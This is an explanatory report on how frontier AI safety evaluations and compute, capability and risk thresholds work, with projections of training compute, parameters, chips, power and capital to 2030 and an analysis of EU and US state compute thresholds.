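# How evaluation methods and safety thresholds must change as frontier AI models scale

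## Frontier models, safety evaluations and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) is at or near the highest of its time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and summarising legal documents. Developers use safety evaluations to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before release. Developers and governments also set thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one should receive closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. A threshold may be an amount of training compute or a dangerous skill that the model shows in a test.

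Frontier models are usually defined by comparison with the most advanced models available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its definition from the British government, which at first compared models with "today's most advanced models" and later dropped the word "today's". The paper's examples in June 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, includes none of these among its language systems and instead lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A rule about "the most advanced models" therefore covers different systems from one year to the next, while a numerical threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

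### How developers make a frontier model

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number that training adjusts. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Sparse models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process any one word.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data and run it through the network. For text, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised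 chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

Developers then refine the base model in what they call post-training. One method is to continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process scores each output and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

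Inference is the use of a trained model. Each answer takes some computation, and a developer or user can choose to use more. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer, which helps them solve harder problems. For most of the past decade, gains in capability came largely from bigger training runs. The same report finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser, a memory and other tools, turning it into an agent that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. What a trained model can do therefore depends partly on the software around it and on how much computation it can use.

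Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The total grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, so people in the field often use "scale" loosely to mean all three. FLOP, an amount, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, a speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states might control AI through its hardware, mentions typical regulatory figures of 10^20 FLOPS for the capacity of a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster of that capacity running at full speed would finish a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

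### Three questions about a model

Evaluators can test what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. The results can differ widely for the same model. Suppose the concern is a break-in at a bank's computer network. To test ability, evaluators may remove the model's restrictions, give it good tools, and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a replica of the network. To test tendencies, they may give it a harmless task that is easier with stolen passwords and watch whether it steals them. To test safeguards, they may pose as criminals, ask in a dozen disguised ways for help with the break-in, and count how often the model complies.

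Capability evaluations test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy from an industry body of AI developers, describes a "maximal" version, which tries to find the upper limit of a harmful capability. Evaluators run it when the model is at its strongest, typically after it has learned to follow instructions and before developers add guardrails. They may use further training, careful prompting and additional software to bring out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. The Forum adds that evaluators should have a particular adversary in mind, such as a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power or data for retraining, rather than assume an attacker with unlimited resources.

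*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates assessments of a model's propensities, or tendencies, from assessments of its capabilities, and divides each group by whether researchers look inside the system or only at its outputs. The paper finds that most current safety assessments resemble questionnaires designed for language models. It argues that a model's answers to such questions are poor evidence of how safe the same model is when it acts as an agent with tools.

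Safeguard evaluations test a model after the developer has added protections, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Some test for general weaknesses, such as a prompt that defeats every protection at once. Others focus on one field and measure, for example, how reliably the protections withhold information useful for creating new pathogens. The Forum recommends that developers repeat these tests whenever they train the model further, add a tool or build the model into a larger system.

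Safety arguments usually start with capability. If a model cannot break into the network even under the most favourable conditions, its inclinations and safeguards matter little for that danger. If it can, safety depends on them. One known weakness of safeguards is that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo a model's training to refuse, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out.

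Evaluators use several methods to answer these questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, usually automated, so anyone can compare models with one another and over time. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws in which testers, mostly human experts, act as attackers. It is good at finding problems nobody had listed, but less good at measuring how common they are. In an uplift study, researchers divide people into two groups, give one the AI model and the other only a tool such as web search, and ask both to carry out the same steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds. Uplift studies provide evidence about capability, though they test a person using a model rather than the model alone.

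### The parts of a threshold

Someone has to decide how to respond to a test result, and a threshold is a rule that sets this response in advance. It takes the form "if the measured quantity reaches T, do Y", and it specifies the quantity, how to measure it, the level T, and the response Y.

Short statements of if-then commitments are often incomplete. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule that if a model has capability X, development or deployment must stop until mitigations Y are in place. This rule includes a capability and a consequence, but it does not specify how to establish that the model has X or how much of X is enough, so two developers could adopt the same rule and behave quite differently.

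Even a measure as simple as training compute can be counted in different ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large pretraining run, because that count fits the known relation between compute and performance and doesn't need to be updated after each round of fine-tuning. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model near a compute threshold could therefore be above it under one method and below it under the other.

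Three kinds of threshold recur in AI policy, each set on a different quantity. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which extra duties apply to a model. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous skill at which a developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares AI developers' published policies and finds such thresholds in them. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries, including American aviation, have long used such limits.

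| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations used to train a model | Help a model can give to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon | Probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing |
| Measurement | Count or estimate of the operations | Capability evaluations, including uplift studies | Estimates from past data, models and expert judgement |
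| Level | More than 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | A description in words, such as guidance through every main step | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| Consequence | Legal presumption of "high impact capabilities", with extra duties | Stronger safeguards before release | Further safety measures, then a new estimate |

Koessler and colleagues use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast but only loosely related to harm, so they would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are more closely related to harm and easier to assess than risk, which makes them suitable as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk is the ultimate concern, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would use them only as one input to decisions.

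Setting thresholds early has two advantages over judging each model as it arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A threshold partly resolves this dilemma by postponing costly measures while specifying in advance what evidence will trigger them. Koessler and colleagues also observe that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable once the results are in. A threshold set beforehand makes this self-deception harder, though they concede that the company may then have an incentive to keep its risk estimate below the threshold.

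### What a threshold set in advance takes for granted

Safety thresholds set today rest on assumptions about models that do not yet exist. Four of these are that scale predicts capability, that capability predicts risk, that tests reveal capability, and that there will be time to act after a model crosses a threshold. Thresholds depend on these assumptions to different degrees. For example, legally classifying a model by its compute requires no test of its abilities, while a capability threshold does not require any particular relationship between compute and capability. Later sections examine each assumption.

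Every compute threshold depends on the premise that scale predicts capability. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and its performance. The AI Act relies on such a relation when it treats cumulative compute as one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do. For the premise to hold, models above the threshold should mostly be the capable ones, and few capable models should fall below it. The premise must also continue to hold as training methods change, and the Act's recital accordingly calls for the threshold to be adjusted over time.

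The risk from a model's capability also depends on conditions outside the model. Knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine may help a terrorist design a poison, but harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, has access to the model and can obtain the materials. It depends, too, on how well society has prepared. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a later piece on "tripwire" capabilities (those that should trigger new precautions), therefore asks that each tripwire have a plausible threat model, an account of how a model with that capability would endanger society at large. Koessler and colleagues want the account to include likelihood. They think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and seldom how probable that is, which can set the threshold too low.

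For a capability threshold to be triggered at the right time, tests must reveal what a model can do. Passing a test is direct evidence that the model has an ability, at least under the test's conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to elicit it. The tests must also resemble the situations where harm would occur. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it has reached the market.

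Finally, a threshold must leave time to act. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director, Chris Painter says that thresholds commonly trigger information security requirements. A company needs time to build strong protection against the theft of its weights. How much warning it gets depends on the quantity the threshold is set on. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before a run begins, but it can measure a capability only once it has at least a partly trained model to test. METR's template for a company policy therefore provides for evaluations during development as well as before and after deployment, and for safeguards that are in place before the hazardous capability appears. Acting in time also matters because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. One way to gain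 time is to set T below the level thought dangerous, which leaves a safety margin. A wider margin gives more time but imposes safeguards on more models that would have been harmless without them.

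## How large frontier models may become by 2030

How much warning a threshold gives depends on how fast models grow. A widely cited forecast is that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Training compute is only one measure of size, and the others have grown at very different rates.

### Four meanings of size

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory a server needs to hold it, and its active parameter count determines how much calculation each word takes. The two counts are the same in a dense model, but in a sparse model the active count can be much smaller. Mistral Large 4, a sparse model from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Llama 3 405B, an older dense model from Meta, has less than half as many parameters but uses all 405 billion of them for every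 word, about eight times as many as Mistral Large 4 uses.

For pretraining compute, only the active parameters count. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

Training a sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training a dense model of the same total size on the same data would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold.

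Training compute does not always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for its immediate predecessor. It explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that the big companies were also using a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a company should be sure of its algorithm before it pays for a very large run.

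Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half the operations for the same result, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute. Developers can count operations, but they have to estimate the gain from algorithms, which Epoch AI puts at about threefold a year, with a range of two to six.

### How fast training compute has grown

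Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year. Epoch AI's 2025 projections used 4.6× a year.

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the developers of the closed models of 2026 do not publish their training compute. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about the first run of 10^27 FLOP, noted that exact figures are often proprietary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Companies' average transparency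 score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added to the index that year.

Parameter counts have become just as hard to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and development*, reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising. Frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts, so the published figures may not reflect the size of the largest models.

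Outsiders can still estimate the compute used in a training run from the hardware a company is likely to have. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) puts the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. Nesov assumes about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or Amazon chips with similar total capacity, running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. If he is right, frontier training compute grew only about 2.6-fold in the year after Grok 4. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because his figure is an informed guess and leaves out post-training. Outsiders know little about the most recent part of the trend, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

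### How Epoch AI builds its projection

For its 2025 projections, Epoch AI calculated the largest future training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the performance that a dollar buys and the length of the run:

training compute = cluster cost × useful operations per second per dollar × seconds of training

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a recent growth rate for each factor in training compute. Spending on the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year, chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold, and the median projection for training time grows about 1.13-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6. Spending accounts for most of this growth, so uncertainty about spending matters most.

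On Epoch AI's central assumptions, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. It costs roughly $36,000 including its share of the server and network, which is the midpoint of Epoch's price range. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 × 10^10 operations per second in mid-2023. If that figure grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, it will reach about 7.6 × 10^10 by the start of 2030, and a $200 billion cluster bought then would perform 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. If training time also grows from 100 days in 2025 to 184 days, a run on that cluster would use about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

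Epoch AI considers three levels of spending. The figures in the last column of the table come from applying the rough calculation above to each level, so they are approximate and not Epoch AI's own.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | What would have to happen | Approximate largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Companies finish the clusters under construction, then stop increasing investment after disappointing progress | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
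| Median | $200 billion | Investment continues to grow about threefold a year, supported by similar growth in revenue | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation soon, and companies build faster than planned | 1 × 10^30 FLOP |

The scenarios rest partly on judgement. Epoch AI chose them after looking at historical trends and announced construction plans, and compared them with forecasts from 13 of its own staff. It first assumed about $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but lowered both because they implied too much electricity use.

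Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trend in training compute to about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to finish such a run. The report describes the projected compute as 1,000 times that of the largest models of its day and compares the increase to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That multiple implies that the largest models used about 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so the increase over Grok 4 would be 200 times.

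### Five years of growth from Grok 4

A simpler extrapolation starts with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and multiplies it by a constant factor each year until mid-2030. A factor of 4.6 or 5 continues the trend in training runs. A factor of 2.5 matches the yearly growth since 2024 in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, according to an October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Growth per year | Increase over five years | Largest run in mid-2030 |
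|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 98 times | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 4.6 times | 2,060 times | 1.0 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP |

Assuming growth of 5-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold raises the result by half, which matters little because the starting figure is itself an estimate. Assuming 4.6-fold instead of 2.5-fold raises it about twentyfold. A developer whose training runs grew 2.5-fold a year would reach 10^30 FLOP more than three years after one whose runs grew 4.6-fold.

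Even in the slowest case, the largest training run of 2030 would be about 5,000 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can therefore tell without an accurate forecast that frontier models will far exceed that threshold, but they need one to set a threshold today that will pick out only the largest models of 2030. Epoch AI's figure of 10^29 FLOP corresponds to growth of about 2.9 times a year from Grok 4, much closer to the slowest case than a reader would expect from a report about continuing the trend.

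### How many parameters these models may have

The total number of parameters depends on both training compute and the servers that will run the model. A company has to serve the model to users at a reasonable speed, and Nesov derives a limit on its size from the servers' memory.

A server must read through the model's weights on each pass that produces new tokens for many users at once. Nesov aims for 80 tokens per second for each user and assumes three tokens per pass, so a pass may take at most 37.5 milliseconds. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers needs 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, half of which holds weights and half the stored context of users' conversations. Reading the context takes 12 milliseconds however many racks share the model, and reading the weights takes another 12 for each rack. Two racks therefore need 36 milliseconds, and a third would exceed the limit. Each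 rack has about 14 terabytes of memory. With half of it holding weights at four bits per parameter, two racks can hold a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

The limit on model size rises quickly as Nvidia builds larger systems. SemiAnalysis (2026), a semiconductor research firm, describes Nvidia's new plans for machines that join several racks, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152. Nesov projects the size of both the training run and the model from this kind of hardware and estimates of each AI company's electricity supply.

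| Year of model | Pretraining compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Limit from server memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 FLOP | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
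| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 FLOP | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

Nesov estimates the compute available in 2030 from the electricity and chips a single company may have, and his figure matches the one in *AI in 2030*. His calculation could also explain why models stayed at around a trillion parameters for years. He estimates that a model with about 4.2 trillion parameters would have made the best use of the compute behind a 2024 model, but that year's servers could hold only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at the target speed.

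Most of the jump from 30 trillion total parameters in 2027 to 240 trillion in 2028 comes from an assumption about design. Nesov expects the new servers to let developers raise the ratio of total to active parameters from 8 to 30, while active parameters only double that year. From 2026 to 2028, total parameters grow 24-fold, active parameters sixfold and training compute 15-fold. Nesov counts the sparser design's greater efficiency as a further doubling, but a shortage of data offsets part of the gain, so he puts the growth in effective compute at perhaps 20-fold. The parameter counts alone therefore exaggerate how much more capable the 2028 model is likely to be.

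One reader of the post argued that a newer scaling law calls for more data per parameter at this scale, which would mean fewer active parameters for the same compute. The same reader pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much training data they have. Another cited reports of further delays to the Kyber racks, on which the 2028 figure depends. Nesov warns that a sudden algorithmic advance could make the projection irrelevant. The compute figures in his table are more reliable than the parameter counts, which rest on the same assumptions plus others about model design and data.

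### Training time

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth cannot continue for long because chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a competitor who starts later may finish with a better model. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are no longer worthwhile. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

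If training runs stopped getting longer and the other factors kept growing at their old rates, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

### Chips

The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At the efficiency assumed above, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days and complete a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have a similar capacity by the end of 2027, enough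 for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Runs ten times larger than Grok 4's are therefore physically possible now.

A run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would need about 23 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips sold through 2025. The world should have many times that number by 2030, but it is harder to predict how large a share one run can use. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If runs grow 4.6-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% by 2030. If capacity instead grows threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the share would be about 20%. Longer runs would lower both shares.

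The leading companies' total chip capacity also cannot outgrow the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15–20% of operating capacity at the end of that year. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, it will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

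Companies also need chips to serve their users, which could in principle leave fewer for training. *AI in 2030* argues that this is unlikely, because a better-trained model needs less inference compute to give answers of the same quality. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training. Evidence so far suggests that ten times as much training compute can replace about nine-tenths of the inference compute, so the company could get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. This is a reason to use a lot of compute for training in general, but a company may still prefer post-training and experiments to one enormous pretraining run, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

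### Power

Electricity use grows more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the difference to more efficient chips, less precise number formats and longer runs. Power for the largest training runs has still multiplied by 2.1 each year. *AI in 2030* put the largest runs of 2025 at more than 100 megawatts and projects about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. It says that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by then. It also notes that developers have begun training across several data centres, which would let them draw on several local grids. Solar power with batteries and off-grid gas generators, it adds, can both increase supply quickly.

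In Epoch AI's earlier scenarios, the power needed for training depends heavily on spending. In the median scenario, all notable training runs together need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, around half of the power Epoch AI expects to be available for AI worldwide. It considers this feasible. In the aggressive scenario, they need 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls "plausible but unlikely". This would require the highest published forecast of AI power demand to come true and almost all of the supply to go to training.

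Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so permits and satellite images already show much of the capacity for 2028 but little of the capacity for 2030.

### Data

Training datasets for language models have grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, and on current trends a frontier training run could use all of it before 2030. Images, audio and video might expand the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does.

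Developers can also generate data with their existing models. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Researchers estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of generated tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Generating data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and nobody yet knows how far the benefits extend beyond these fields.

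Nesov is more pessimistic. He assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique data, only a tenth of what the 2030 run could best use. The developer can still spend 10^29 FLOP by making the model about three times larger and repeating the data about three times, but each operation then improves the model less. A shortage of data may therefore not slow the growth of training compute, but it may weaken the link between compute and capability on which compute thresholds depend.

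### Capital

Epoch AI treats money as the most uncertain limit. Its November 2026 dashboard shows that the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

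Revenue has so far supported this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in August Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's expansion. The large cloud companies have less room to increase spending. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on reserves or outside finance.

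Later in the decade, once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if total investment more than doubles each year, even with better chips. Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. The institute thinks this growth is possible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, it expects compute growth to slow around the end of the decade but not stop, since even a constant budget would keep adding chips to the total for years.

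## Compute thresholds and what growth does to them

Compute thresholds in current law are fixed numbers of operations, so more models exceed them each year as training runs grow. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a model with dangerous skills can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would leave regulators with fewer models to examine, but they would miss more of the dangerous ones.

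### The limits in law

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has high impact capabilities and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises on the Act.

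The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, those that match or exceed the best capabilities recorded so far. It estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

California's limit is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot get below the limit by switching to integer arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, whereas *Training Compute Thresholds* had recommended counting only pretraining. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute on it, so the law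 can apply to the company before the model is finished.

SB 53 then divides these developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

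New York and Illinois have followed the same pattern. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on California's law and New York's RAISE Act, and all three require large frontier developers to adopt a safety framework. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its third-party audit requirement starts a year later. Another law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will operate in all three states.

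The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if their compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on those models' outputs if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The state later brought its law closer to California's.

### Who can change them

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. Article 51 requires this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but sets no timetable. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which could be a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware lets more companies reach it, and that could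 be a reason to raise it if the threshold is supposed to pick out only the leaders.

Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

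A year later the Commission had still not acted. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

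California reviews its definitions on a fixed schedule but is slower to change them. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" among the definitions to be reviewed, so the department could propose changing the compute limit, the revenue limit or both. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, and lawmakers would have to pass another act to change either limit.

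### How many models a fixed limit will catch

In a 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning estimate how many models will exceed the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP and a limit of 10^26 FLOP over time. They use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to see how releases from 2017 to 2023 were distributed by training compute. They then build scenarios for that distribution in each year to 2028 and count the models above each limit. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, each with 90% confidence.

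The number of models above a fixed compute limit rises quickly because the limit covers more of the distribution as training runs grow. Suppose the largest run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and most developers train models with between a hundredth and a half of that. A limit of 10^26 FLOP then covers one or two models. If every run grows fivefold a year, the largest will use 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP after three years, and a model with a hundredth of that compute will also be above the limit. The limit will then cover nearly every developer, even though none has moved closer to the frontier.

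Epoch AI reaches its forecast in a similar way. It projects the largest run of each year, as described in the previous section, and uses data from 2010 to 2024 to measure how the training compute of past models was distributed relative to the largest run of their time. It adjusts this distribution for the number of models it expects within a factor of ten of the largest run. Finally, it draws one model from the distribution for each release it expects that year and counts those above the limit.

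| Scenario | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. In the median scenario, about 80 models exceed that threshold by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Interpolating smoothly between these figures gives roughly 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts use the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

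The scenarios' counts differ by a factor of nearly nine, but even the lowest is far more than a handful. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to be average for a notable model by 2030. Legislators chose a limit at that level to separate a few leading models from the rest, and it would no longer do so.

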